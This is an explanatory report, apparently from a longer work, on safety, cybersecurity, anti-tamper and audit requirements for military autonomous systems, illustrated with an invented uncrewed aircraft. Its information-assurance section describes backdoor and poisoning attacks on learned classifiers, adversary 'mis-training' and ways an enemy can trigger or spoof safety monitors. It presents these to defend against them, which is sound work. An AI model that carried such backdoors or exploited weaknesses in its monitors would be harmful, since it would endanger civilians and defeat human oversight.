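# Safety, Information Assurance, Anti-Tamper and Audit Trails as Requirements for Military Autonomous Systems

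## What it means to trust a military autonomous system

A military autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses its own actions within set limits, without an operator directing each one. Some are vehicles, such as aircraft, boats and ground robots. Others are only software, such as tools that plan air missions or sort surveillance imagery. An autonomous system generates several possible courses of action and selects among them, whereas a device that can only follow fixed rules is automated. People still set the goal and the limits and supervise at some level, but the system may operate for minutes or hours without anyone making the individual decisions.

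Armed forces will use a military autonomous system only if people have grounds to rely on it. Those people include the operator, the commander who sends it out, the designers, the testers, the lawmakers and the public in whose name it may use force. Defence departments try to supply these grounds partly through four main kinds of engineering requirements. System safety guards against accidents, meaning harm that comes from the system's own faults, its design or misunderstandings between operator and machine. Information assurance, which US policy now mostly calls cybersecurity, guards against an adversary who reads, alters or blocks the data, software and links on which the system depends. Anti-tamper guards against an adversary who has obtained the equipment and tries to extract or alter its critical technology. An audit trail is a protected record of inputs, decisions, actions and human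 commands that helps people establish what happened when something goes wrong.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a system. Trustworthiness is the degree to which the system behaves competently, reliably and with integrity in its intended use. Trust is calibrated when it matches the system's trustworthiness. It can be too low, as when people leave a sound system unused because they have not seen it work, or too high, as when they rely on a poor one because it has not yet been used in the conditions in which it fails.

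When military users trust autonomous systems too little, they leave working functions unused. *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) is an early official account of this problem, written by a task force of the Defense Science Board, an independent committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense. The report found that the services were underusing proven functions, including automatic take-off and landing, waypoint navigation and automatic return to base after a lost link. Automatic take-off and landing was making uncrewed aircraft safer where units used it, so the reluctance presumably led to lost aircraft as well as wasted staff time. Distrust was only one cause. The report also blames poor design, hurried deployment and badly coordinated research. Users had reason for their distrust, since no uncrewed autonomous system had formally completed operational testing before the Department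 of Defense released it to the field, and forces often first learned to use these systems in combat.

When people trust a machine too much, they let it continue into situations its designers did not prepare it for. The Defense Science Board's task force called many designs of the time brittle because they performed well in the situations their designers understood but broke down in others. It linked the new ways in which such designs fail to deaths from friendly fire, citing research on the Patriot air-defence missile system after the second Gulf War. Brittleness does most harm when someone is still relying on the machine as it fails, and a person who has handed over a task is badly placed to notice the failure. The task force observed that an operator absorbed in other work struggles to identify and correct a sudden fault.

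The Defense Science Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) states that both over-trust and under-trust, whether they arise in design, development or operations, lead people to misapply the system. The aim is therefore to calibrate trust, which sometimes means lowering it.

Trust in a military autonomous system is, in practice, a judgement about particular tasks more than about the whole machine. The U.S. Air Force's *Autonomous Horizons* (2015) envisions airmen deciding where and when to use autonomy based on their trust in it, their ability to verify what it is doing and the risk of the operation.

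Soldiers may find it harder than expected to trust an autonomous weapon. They know how to trust equipment and comrades, but Danks and Roff (2014), in *How to Not Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, argued that an autonomous weapon fits neither pattern. Trust in equipment depends on knowing what it will do, and an autonomous weapon can behave in new ways even in familiar conditions. The weapon also has no human beliefs, desires or reasons, so soldiers can't trust it as they trust a comrade, by knowing why he acts. Danks and Roff concluded that more autonomy means less trust, at least for near-future weapons. Whether engineering can overcome this is disputed, but it can make a machine more trustworthy and give people better evidence about it.

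### An example aircraft

An invented uncrewed aircraft, one of a fleet of 200, serves as the example here. It flies for six hours at a time and can lose its radio link for 30 minutes. It finds vehicles on the ground with a classifier, a program that has learned from examples to recognise categories of object. The aircraft fires only at targets an operator has selected. Engineers update its software every month and plan a second version that would select its own targets, but only enemy radars.

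An operator might sensibly let an autonomous aircraft land itself in any weather the testers have tried, rely on its classifier in open desert but not in a town, and be more cautious for a while after each monthly update. Each of these decisions about trust needs different evidence.

### Trustworthiness by design and in use

The Defense Science Board argued in 2016 that trust in an autonomous system depends on both its design and its operation. Designers must establish trustworthiness before the system enters service by building it for competence, reliability and integrity. Because the Board considered it inevitable that a system's dependability would vary from one setting to another, people must also be able to tell during operation whether the system is still within its "envelope of competence", the range of conditions it can handle, and to act if it is not.

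Suppose the designers trained the example aircraft's classifier on vehicles in dry, open country. Good test results from such country justify trust there but are weak evidence of how the aircraft will perform over snow. An operator who flies it over snow needs some sign that conditions have changed, perhaps a warning that the images no longer resemble the training data, and a way to stop the search or bring the aircraft home. During 30 minutes without a link, the operator has neither, and the only protection is what the designers built into the aircraft.

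Most commercial automation operates under easier conditions than military systems do. A warehouse owner can lay out the building to suit the robots, leave the hard cases to human staff, and assume that nobody is trying to make the robots fail. The Defense Science Board pointed out that military users often have none of these advantages. They must operate in the environment as they find it, and in contested areas people may be unable to step in when the machine falls short. An intelligent opponent is also trying to defeat the system by deceiving it, attacking it directly, or raising the chance that it will kill civilians or friendly troops.

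The last of these methods attacks trust in the machine as much as the machine itself. An opponent who can induce a few such incidents may not need to shoot down the fleet, because its owner, or the allies who host it, may ground it. US Senator Gallego (2026) raised this worry in a letter asking how the Pentagon was balancing rapid adoption against the risk of foreign manipulation meant to cause friendly fire or civilian harm. Ordinary reliability figures are not enough to assess this risk, because they describe how often a system fails when conditions vary by chance, while an adversary looks for the worst conditions and repeats them.

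Even a well-built machine can be hard to trust, and the Defense Science Board listed six groups of reasons. A machine may use different sensors from its human partners and reach its output by a route that no person would take. It may have no means of detecting trouble in itself or its surroundings, from a low battery to ice on a wing to a false GPS signal. Operator and machine may be working towards different goals: in some airliner accidents of the 1990s the crew was trying to stay on the approach path while the flight computer was executing a go-around. Clumsy interfaces slow communication when time is short. A system that learns in service outgrows the tests it passed beforehand. The last group consists of shortfalls in four properties:

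- Observability: people can see the relevant facts about the machine's state and activity. For the example aircraft, that includes which vehicle it is tracking and whether its navigation signal is good.
- Predictability: people can anticipate what it will do next, such as where it will fly if the link drops.
- Directability: people can intervene, correct it or stop it in time.
- Auditability: afterwards, people can obtain from it an unalterable and comprehensible record of the reasoning behind its decisions and actions.

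The four engineering requirements do not cover all of this. An audit trail directly supports auditability. Observability and directability depend heavily on the operator's controls and displays, which US policy addresses in separate clauses. Encryption and tamper-proofing do not help an operator tell what the aircraft is about to do.

### How the concerns became requirements

The main US rules are in a short policy document, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), usually cited as DoD Directive 3000.09. The department issued it four months after the Board's first report and reissued it in January 2023 as *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). In June 2026 the president ordered a further update in The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The wording discussed here is from the 2023 text.

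The central purpose of both versions is to reduce the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to an unintended engagement, meaning the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. Their design clauses differ in ways that matter for the four requirements.

| Subject | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents | "Safeties" | System safety, under Military Standard 882E |
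| Captured equipment | Anti-tamper mechanisms | Anti-tamper mechanisms |
| Data, software and links | Information assurance | Cybersecurity |
| Understanding and review | No separate design clause | Technologies and data sources that relevant personnel can see into, audit and explain |
| Feedback to operators on system status | "Traceable" | "Transparent" |
| What testing and training must achieve | "Ensure" proper functioning | "Provide sufficient confidence" in it |

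Some of this is a change of vocabulary. The Department of Defense had already moved from "information assurance" to "cybersecurity" elsewhere, and *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), as amended in May 2017, cites a 2014 instruction on cybersecurity in place of the older one on information assurance. The move from "safeties" to "system safety" looks more substantial. A safety can be a single device, such as the catch on a rifle, whereas system safety is a discipline of finding hazards, rating their risk and reducing it. The 2023 text ties system safety to a published military standard.

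Both versions require designers to provide "appropriate" protection, consistent with the possible consequences of an unintended engagement or of outside interference. A missile-armed aircraft therefore needs more protection than a device that only jams radios, but the clause sets no numerical standard and leaves much to judgement. The 2023 version describes interference more broadly. The 2012 text referred to loss of control to unauthorised parties, which suggests hijacking. The 2023 text refers to unauthorised parties interfering with the system's operation, which includes an enemy feeding it a false position without taking control.

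The 2023 definition of "failure" is broader still, covering human error, malfunctions and software coding errors as well as jamming, decoys, cyber-attacks and infiltration of the supply chain. Under the directive, these are all causes of the same bad outcome, though safety and security engineers might regard them as different subjects. That shared outcome is a large part of why safety, anti-tamper and cybersecurity appear together in one line. The same definition says that minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting mission objectives, so it would exclude a weapon that was perfectly safe only because it never fired.

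The substantive addition is the clause on auditing, which requires designers to choose technology and data whose workings the relevant staff can inspect, audit and explain. *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (Scharre, 2023) links the clause to the spread of deep learning since 2012. The behaviour of deep learning systems depends on large numbers of learned numerical settings, and people often cannot explain a given output by inspecting them. Scharre, who led the group that drafted the original directive, also noted that the wording follows the department's AI ethical principles. The clause therefore has a different origin from the Board's 2016 call for auditable machines, although the two have similar aims.

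The Secretary of Defense adopted those principles in February 2020, and the 2023 text reproduces all five:

- Responsible: personnel exercise appropriate judgement and care, and remain responsible for how the department develops and uses AI.
- Equitable: the department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias.
- Traceable: relevant personnel understand the technology and how the department develops and operates it, with the help of auditable methods, data sources and documentation.
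- Reliable: each AI capability has explicit, well-defined uses, and the department tests its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses across its whole life.
- Governable: people can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and can disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

Neither the traceability principle nor the new design clause explicitly requires an onboard recorder. A programme could try to comply by keeping good records of only its training data and design decisions. Those records would help an investigator learn how engineers built the example aircraft's classifier, but not why an aircraft flagged a particular vehicle. The Board's version of auditability goes further and requires a lasting record of the reasoning behind particular decisions and actions. The practical argument for reading the directive that way is that it is hard to see how anyone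 could audit an engagement without a record of it.

Some revisions made the policy stricter, but Scharre called the change from "ensure" to "provide sufficient confidence" a softer requirement. The new wording is arguably also more realistic, since no test programme can try every situation that a learned classifier will meet. Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, judged that the update overall clarified the policy without substantially changing it. That seems fair for the core definitions and the review process, but less so for designers, who acquired a duty of transparency with no direct counterpart in the 2012 design clause.

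### What the directive covers

The directive's 2023 text covers both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems. Under US policy, a weapon system is autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, it can choose targets and attack them with no more input from an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only the targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. The directive excludes unarmed platforms, cyberspace capabilities, mines, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, and any autonomous system that is not a weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that it also does not bind the Central Intelligence Agency, which has played an active part in the use of armed drones.

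The current version of the example aircraft is semi-autonomous. All the design requirements apply to it, but it does not need the two senior reviews that the directive requires for most autonomous weapons. The planned second version, which would select radars itself, would need both reviews.

The 2012 directive also had a rule that fits this aircraft closely. Designers of an uncrewed platform carrying a semi-autonomous weapon had to make sure that, if the link degraded or was lost, the system would not select and engage targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. The 2023 text has no such rule. If engineers deliberately built an aircraft to choose its own targets when the link dropped, it would have an autonomous mode and so would need senior approval. But that classification depends on what the designers intend, and the danger when a link is lost is largely that the aircraft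 will do something they did not intend. Protection against that now comes from the general duty to minimise failures.

The directive excludes unarmed platforms, yet the Defense Science Board estimates that the overwhelming majority of potential military uses of autonomy are non-lethal. The directive's requirements for safety, anti-tamper, cybersecurity and auditability would not apply to a scout version of the example aircraft with the same classifier but no missiles, even if commanders used its reports to decide where to send the armed aircraft.

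## System safety: finding hazards and limiting what the machine can do

The unarmed scout version of the example aircraft falls outside DoD Directive 3000.09, but its builders would probably still have to do system safety work, because the Pentagon can require it in a contract for any kind of equipment. Military Standard 882E, *System Safety* (2012), describes the method, which covers hardware and software from design to disposal.

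The standard defines a hazard as a condition that could lead to a mishap, which is an event that unintentionally causes death, injury, illness, or damage to property or the environment. It is a mishap if the aircraft's missile hits a bus, but not if it destroys the tank that the operator selected. Unintended engagements therefore go through the same process as engine fires. The standard aims for acceptable risk within the limits of cost, time and military usefulness, so a programme can comply fully and still field a weapon that will occasionally kill the wrong people.

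### The hazard process

A programme starts by documenting its safety approach and setting up a hazard tracking system, a shared database that tracks each hazard from discovery until an official accepts the remaining risk. Engineers then search for hazards in the hardware, software, intended use and interfaces, including interfaces with people. For uncrewed systems, they can start from the lists in the Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021), which include loss of communications, mistakes in telling targets apart, unsafe returns to base, and mission data that differ from the training data.

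Engineers next rate each hazard by the severity and probability of the mishap it could cause. The severity rating "catastrophic" covers any death, permanent total disability, irreversible and significant environmental damage, or a loss of at least $10 million. "Negligible" means at most a minor injury, minimal environmental damage, or a loss under $100,000. The severity and probability ratings together give a risk level.

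| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A sixth level, "eliminated", is for hazards that engineers have removed. The severity scale puts any number of deaths in the same category, so an engagement that might kill one civilian is rated the same as one that might kill forty.

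Fleet size also affects how to read the probabilities. The standard describes a "remote" event as one that is unlikely in the life of one item but can reasonably be expected across a fleet. Suppose each of the 200 example aircraft flies 100 missions a year. A fault that occurs once in 100,000 missions would occur about once every thousand years on a single aircraft, but about every five years across the fleet.

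The standard then ranks the ways of reducing a risk, with the most effective first. Take the hazard that the operator selects a vehicle, the link drops, and the aircraft loses track of the vehicle, picks up a different one and fires at it. The options might be:

1. Eliminate the hazard by design: the aircraft cannot fire at all while the link is down.
2. Change the design to make the mishap rarer or less severe: a target selection expires after 20 seconds without a link.
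3. Add an engineered safety feature: a separate circuit interrupts the firing sequence if tracking breaks even briefly.
4. Add a warning: the display tells the operator that tracking has broken, which is no help until the link returns.
5. Rely on procedures and training: operators learn not to select targets when the signal is weak.

Programmes should avoid relying on the fifth option alone when a mishap could be catastrophic or critical. The first option is the safest, but it lets an enemy stop the aircraft from firing by jamming the link. The standard lets a programme move down the list when a better measure is not feasible, and much of the argument in a safety review is presumably about what counts as feasible.

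After engineers have checked that the chosen measures work, an official must accept the remaining risk before the programme exposes people or equipment to it. Under Pentagon acquisition policy, the service's acquisition executive can accept high risks, and the program executive officer, who oversees a group of programmes, can accept serious ones. The program manager can accept medium and low risks. A user representative must also agree to any serious or high risk. These rules prevent a program manager with a deadline from accepting a high risk alone, although the manager's own team usually produces the rating. Test flights need their own acceptance decisions, and new evidence from operational use can reopen earlier decisions.

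Revision E is still current. The U.S. Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) amended it as Change 1, and the U.S. Air Force (2026) still cited it in a safety supplement dated 1 May 2026. Hales (2023) explained in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* that the amendment, which was about civilian harm, added a definition of the term and put mitigation of such harm among the requirements a programme may have to identify. The Pentagon plan behind the amendment had asked for weapon features such as a planned way to abort after launch. The main changes Hales listed do not include the severity scale.

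A replacement has been slow to arrive. Hales also reported that a Pentagon working group had considered 31 non-government standards and found only one worth a full evaluation. The group rejected that one partly because it had no mandatory risk matrix and did not require approval before exposing people to a hazard. DeLuca and Vega (2024) reported in *MIL-STD-882E* that reviewers had found 62 gaps in the existing standard by October 2024. The plan was to publish a revision F and then a revision G, if the department approved.

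### How the standard treats software

Engineers can estimate how often a bearing will fail by counting failures of similar bearings, but software does not wear out. A coding error is present from the first day and causes problems whenever certain inputs trigger it. Most military software is also too specialised for the failure history of other programs to help much in predicting its failures. The Department of Defense therefore requires a different method of assessing risk for software, which combines the severity of the possible mishap with the degree of control the software has over it.

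There are five software control categories. Combining a category with a severity gives a software criticality index from 1 to 5, where 1 requires the most work.

| Control category | What the software does | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hazardous equipment, and nobody and nothing else can reliably step in to prevent a mishap | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
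| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls hazardous equipment but leaves time for independent safeguards, or shows a warning on which an operator must act at once | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that a person or another system must complete, or informs critical decisions, with several independent safeguards | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential | Informs an operator's decisions, but avoiding a mishap does not depend on the operator acting | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
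| 5. No safety impact | Neither controls hazardous equipment nor supplies safety information | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At index 1 the programme must analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety testing. Index 2 drops the code analysis, and index 3 drops the design analysis as well. Index 4 requires only safety-specific testing, and index 5 requires nothing further.

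The category names are easy to misread. "Autonomous" here means that no one can intervene in time, so a simple fixed-rule program that fires an ejector seat could qualify. A sophisticated planning program might fall in category 3 or 4 if a person checks every output. "Semi-autonomous" also has a different meaning here than in Directive 3000.09.

A programme can skip tasks required at index 1, but it must then record the software's contribution to risk as high, and the manager must either fund the work or prepare a formal case for accepting a high risk. Doing all the tasks gives the programme more confidence in the software but does not produce a failure rate.

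### Two functions of the example aircraft

The example aircraft's classifier suggests vehicles and an operator decides which to attack. A wrong decision could kill people, so the severity is catastrophic. Category 3, which would give index 2, assumes several independent safeguards, and here the main one is the operator. Category 3 is plausible if she sees the full video and has a separate display of friendly positions. If she sees a blurred image with a box around it labelled "truck", she is mostly checking the classifier against its own output, and a cautious safety engineer would choose category 2, which gives index 1.

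Return to base rates at least as high, though it seems more routine. When the link drops, software flies the aircraft home for up to 30 minutes and no operator can correct it. The aircraft might collide with an airliner or bring an armed missile down on a runway full of people. Without an independent safeguard on board, the software is in category 1 with catastrophic severity, which gives it an index of 1 and requires the full set of analyses. The 2021 guide recommends that operators be able to set alternative recovery points, and that everyone treat the aircraft as unsafe until someone has verified that it is in a safe state.

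In the planned second version, the aircraft selects enemy radars itself. If it can do so during a link outage, target classification moves into category 1. An operator who watches and has time to stop an attack might bring classification back to category 2, but both categories give index 1 when the severity is catastrophic. The larger change is the loss of the operator's check, on which any lower rating depended. The return-to-base software keeps its rating but has a new hazard: an aircraft heading home could come across a radar and attack it. Engineers would need to ensure that the attack mode cannot be active during the return. The design precepts in the 2021 guide call for preventing such hazardous combinations of modes.

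The guide contains 36 such precepts for managers, operators and designers. They are recommendations, but programmes should document any departure from them and have the right official approve the added risk. A weapon should fire only with the consent of a human or of a "control entity" applying criteria that an operator has set or verified. Under the guide's definition, that entity can be software, so the second version could comply if a person had defined in advance which radars it may attack.

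### The Patriot friendly-fire cases

On 23 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a US Patriot air-defence battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from a mission, killing both crew members. Patriot's software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. A British board of inquiry found that the classification rules were too broad because they covered many missiles that Iraq was not expected to have. The Tornado's identification transponder, which should have replied to the battery's electronic challenge, had probably failed. The battery had not loaded the codes for another identification mode, and it lacked full communications with the wider air-defence network. Its crew believed a missile was coming at them and had little time to decide.

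On 25 March a US F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot radar that appeared to be targeting him, but no one was killed. On 2 April Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the system mistook the aircraft for a ballistic missile. A later Defense Science Board study of Patriot found that its operating procedure was largely automatic and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software.

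The failure came mostly from the interaction of three hazards. A broad classification rule does limited harm if friendly aircraft reliably identify themselves, a dead transponder does limited harm if the crew doubts the classification, and a trusting crew is tolerable if the classification is seldom wrong. An analyst who examined each hazard separately could have rated it as manageable. In the Tornado case, the missing transponder reply also made the false classification more convincing, so two supposed safeguards both failed in ways that made an attack on the aircraft more likely.

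The 2012 standard requires analysts to consider human interfaces, and its optional tasks include a hazard analysis of several systems working together. These provisions are meant for this kind of problem, but they don't guarantee that anyone will think of the fatal combination. For the example aircraft, an analyst should ask what the operator is likely to do when the classifier reports an enemy truck, the display of friendly positions is out of date, and the picture is too poor to show whether the truck is an enemy's.

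### Runtime assurance

Hazard analysis often ends with a useful component that nobody can fully verify. Runtime assurance lets designers use such a component by adding a simple, verified monitor and a simple, verified backup. The complex controller runs the aircraft most of the time, and the monitor switches control to the backup when the aircraft is about to cross a limit. The standards organisation ASTM (2021) set out design and test practices for runtime assurance on uncrewed aircraft. The 2021 Pentagon guide treats it as one form of "deterministic checkpoint", a point at which an operator or predictable software can review the system's planned behaviour and step in.

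Suppose the limit is the edge of the example aircraft's permitted area. Many times a second, the monitor goes through a cycle like this:

1. Estimate the aircraft's position and speed, with a margin for error.
2. Predict where the aircraft will be at the next check if it obeys the complex controller.
3. Work out whether the backup, starting from there, could still turn the aircraft before the edge.
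4. If it could, let the complex controller's command through. If not, start the turn now.
5. Return control only when the aircraft is well inside the area, so that the two controllers do not keep swapping.

In still air, an aircraft flying straight at the boundary needs to begin its turn at a distance of about

d = v² / (g tan φ) + vt + e

where v is its speed, g is gravity, φ is the bank angle, t is the delay before it responds and e is the possible position error. At 50 metres a second, with a 30-degree bank, a one-second delay and an error of 30 metres, d is about 520 metres. Engineers can check this calculation exhaustively. They do not need to understand why the complex controller wanted to fly towards the edge.

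The best-known fielded example is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which the US Air Force began installing in F-16 fighters in 2014. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up hard and returns control to the pilot. In May 2016 it recovered an F-16 over Arizona after a student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn. The Air Force credits the system with saving more than ten pilots. Its designers ranked avoiding harm and staying out of the pilot's way above preventing collisions, because pilots would switch off a system that kept interrupting them.

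The F-16 record is good evidence that a monitor can take over correctly at high speed and close to the ground. It is weaker evidence about autonomous systems, because the "complex controller" was a human pilot, who rarely sets a course that would hit the ground. A learned controller might reach its limits on every mission and encounter the cases in which the monitor is wrong.

The method also needs a limit that the machine can sense, such as altitude, distance from a boundary or time since the last operator command. It suits the requirement in the Department of Defense's 2023 text that weapons complete engagements within the time and area that commanders intend, and otherwise stop or ask an operator. "Do not attack civilians" is harder to enforce this way, because a monitor that could recognise a civilian vehicle would itself be a classifier, with the same weaknesses as the one it was supervising.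 On the second version of the aircraft, a monitor could reject any radar outside an approved area or frequency band, but it could not tell whether the enemy had parked a radar beside a hospital.

A safe action must also be available. An aircraft can usually turn away or hold its fire, but if a weapon defending a ship from missiles holds its fire, people may die. Even flying home is unsafe if the runway is under attack. The monitor and controller may also rely on the same false GPS signal. An enemy who learns what triggers the safe action can set it off.

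Under Standard 882E, adding a monitor to the return-to-base software could move the software from category 1 to category 2. For a catastrophic hazard, however, the index would stay at 1 and the code analysis would still be required. The programme would need several independent safeguards to reach category 3 and avoid that analysis.

### What hazard analysis can do for learned components

Code analysis reveals little about a learned classifier because its behaviour depends mostly on its learned settings. The programme could complete every task at index 1 and still not know when the classifier will mistake a bus for a truck. The U.S. Air Force's airworthiness office warned in *Using AI/Complex Functions to Support Safety Critical Functionality* (2022) that such functions typically do not meet all of its verification expectations for safety-critical software. Because programmes might need special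 architectures and tailored criteria, the office advised them to consult its experts early.

Hazard analysis is still useful, because much of it concerns what happens after the classifier errs. Analysts can list the ways its output could be wrong, trace the consequences of each error, and identify what would prevent them. This can also show how accurate the classifier needs to be. Suppose one in 100 of the vehicles it flags is not a valid target, and the operator misses one such error in 20. If the two mistakes are independent, one flagged vehicle in 2,000 is an invalid target that the operator fails to catch. If seeing the classifier's label leads her to miss half the errors, the figure is one in 200. The classifier is the same in both cases, so the tenfold difference comes from the interface and the operator's training. The analysis shows which error rates matter, but they have to be measured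 in tests.

Recent work mostly tries to supplement hazard analysis with other kinds of evidence. The Military Aviation Authority (2025), which regulates British military flying, recommended combining hazard analysis, performance requirements, data requirements, learning methods and testing to show that a system behaves as intended. For the example aircraft, a data requirement might specify how many images of snow-covered vehicles the training set must contain. The authority also described using conventionally developed safety monitors to keep the whole system within limits, and warned that systems that adapt in flight would be much harder to certify for safety-related functions.

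In the United States, Jin and Kapusta (2025) proposed a framework for military AI built on explicit claims, each with supporting evidence. A claim such as "the classifier will not flag ambulances in desert terrain" is easier to challenge than a general statement that the software is safe. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) notes that Standard 882E gives little detail on which measures suit which level of risk, and shows how a military programme could borrow from the safety standard for road vehicles. That would help with conventional electronics and software, but it would not make a neural network's errors predictable.

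All of this evidence applies only under certain conditions. *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020), a report from a series of expert workshops, concluded that an argument for a system's safety is useful only in its intended context, including the environment and threats it assumes. A classifier can end up outside that context even if nothing on the aircraft changes, for instance when the enemy starts covering its trucks with a new kind of netting.

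An update can also take the machine outside what engineers have validated. According to the 2021 guide, if a machine keeps learning after its decision logic has been validated, the changes nullify that validation, so it must not act on new behaviour until someone has validated it. The example aircraft does not learn in flight, but the same reasoning applies when engineers retrain its classifier on the ground. The new version may be better on average but worse at recognising ambulances, so the programme has to check for such losses whenever a monthly update includes a retrained classifier.

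## Information assurance: protecting data, software and control links

A monthly update can accidentally make the example aircraft's classifier worse. An adversary with access to the update process could do this deliberately, choosing which vehicles the classifier misidentifies and affecting all 200 aircraft at once. Information assurance protects three properties of data, software and links against such an adversary. Confidentiality means only authorised people can read them, integrity means only authorised people can change them, and availability means they work when needed.

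### Why autonomy changes the priorities

Intruders on an office network usually compromise confidentiality by copying files, without stopping the owner's work. The Defense Science Board argued in 2016 that autonomous systems have different priorities. It was less concerned about the theft of secrets, such as the example aircraft's orders, target data and rules of engagement, than about whether the system would be available and perform as directed. Loss of integrity or availability could cause anything from an aborted mission to an attack on the wrong target.

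The main reason is the lack of supervision. If an intruder alters a human pilot's map, the pilot may look out of the window and notice. The aircraft's software acts on the altered map directly, and during a link outage nobody can intervene for up to 30 minutes.

Official guidance does not always use the Board's order. The Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025), which covers every AI system the department uses, describes confidentiality and integrity as often the primary objectives, but notes that AI systems also need availability. It lets the exact ratings depend on the mission, so it differs from the Board less than it appears to. Confidentiality matters most for a tool that summarises intelligence reports, and integrity for an armed aircraft, which must attack only what its operator chose. Confidentiality still matters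 indirectly for the aircraft, because an adversary with a copy of its classifier, perhaps from a captured airframe, can practise deceiving it.

Deliberate corruption also breaks the assumption, common in reliability estimates, that failures are independent. If a random navigation fault affects one aircraft in 100 on a given day, and faults are independent, the chance that it affects all four aircraft in a group is 0.01⁴, or one in 100 million. If the four share a corrupted update, the chance that they all fail together is roughly the chance that the corruption got through. That probability is hard to estimate for a hazard table because past attacks are a poor guide to what an adversary will try next.

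### Where an adversary can attack the example aircraft

| Point of attack | Class of attack | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Supply chain | Flaws or malicious code in bought components | Component lists and build records |
| Training data | Poisoning | Records of where data and models came from |
| Update channel | Malicious or outdated software | Signed updates and secure boot |
| Command link | Jamming, forgery, replay | Authenticated messages; safe behaviour without a link |
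| Satellite navigation | Jamming, spoofing | Cross-checks with other sources of position |
| Sensors | Evasion, decoys | Cross-checks between sensors |

The Defense Science Board would start earlier, with the requirements, because some features create weaknesses however well engineers build them. Its example is the return-to-base mode, which an adversary may be able to trigger. A programme that drops a capability no longer has to defend it.

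### Software before it reaches the aircraft

Much of the aircraft's code would probably come from outside the programme, including its operating system, device drivers and open-source libraries. The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction in force since 8 September 2026, sets the current US rules for such code. (Department of War is the Trump administration's preferred name for the Department of Defense.) The instruction requires a software bill of materials, which lists a program's components and the components inside them. When someone discovers a flaw in an image-decoding library, the programme can search these lists for the versions of the aircraft's software that contain it. The instruction also requires an automated build process that generates a verifiable history of the software and cryptographic evidence that nobody has tampered with it.

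These records would not expose a flaw planted by a supplier's employee, because the component would still be listed under its usual name. Programmes therefore also have to judge the supplier. The instruction directs them to consider the supplier's security practices and possible foreign control. For open-source projects, they are also directed to consider whether an established foundation or a small unaudited group approves changes.

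An intruder on a contractor's network could alter code before the build process records anything. The Pentagon had planned to require outside assessors to certify contractors' cybersecurity, but in July 2026 it halted this phase of its certification program and began a 60-day review, according to Wakeman (2026), in *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day ‘reform’ review*. Self-assessments stayed in place, but they are weaker evidence because contractors who report their own failings could lose contracts.

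A learned classifier has a longer supply chain than ordinary software. According to TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance*, the US National Security Agency and its allies divide it into six parts: training data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and outside services. The least familiar threat is poisoning, in which an adversary corrupts the training data. GovCIO's *AI Risk Framework Can Help Mitigate Machine-Learning Threats*, which summarises work by the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes poisoning that degrades a model on all its inputs from targeted and backdoor poisoning. The first kind would lower test scores. A backdoor might leave the classifier accurate on every vehicle except those with a particular marking, and ordinary tests would miss it unless they happened to include that marking.

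The main defence is provenance, a record of where each image came from, who labelled it and what happened to it afterwards. Engineers compute a hash of the dataset, a short string that changes if anyone alters even one pixel, and sign it. The training software recomputes the hash and stops if it differs. *AI Data Security* (2025), official US guidance, recommends integrity and authenticity checks, encryption and access controls when data is collected.

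A matching hash shows that an image has not changed since someone signed it, but not that the scene was genuine. The Defense Science Board warned that an adversary could "mis-train" a learning system by staging misleading circumstances for it. If engineers retrain a classifier on images from recent missions, an adversary can control part of what it learns without breaking into any system. The programme can limit the damage by testing each version on images gathered separately, and by having analysts check images from enemy-held areas before they enter the training set.

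Finished software then has to reach the aircraft unchanged. A signed update might work like this:

1. A build server packages the reviewed code and the classifier's learned settings, and computes a hash of the package.
2. A secure device signs the hash with a private key that never leaves the device.
3. The aircraft holds the matching public key. It recomputes the hash, checks the signature, and rejects the package if either check fails.
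4. It also rejects versions older than its current one, so that nobody can reinstall a genuine release with a known flaw.
5. At every start-up, code in permanent memory checks the signature on the next program to load, which checks the one after it, and so on up to the classifier. Engineers call this secure boot.

The signature shows who approved the package but doesn't show that its contents are good. If an intruder adds code before the first step or steals the key, the whole fleet will accept the result. Requiring two people to approve each signature reduces that risk, and releasing each update to a few aircraft first limits the harm. The fourth step also creates a problem when a new release turns out to be faulty, because engineers then need an authorised way to restore the old one. The 2026 instruction includes rollback in what resilience requirements must address.

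### Signals that reach the aircraft in flight

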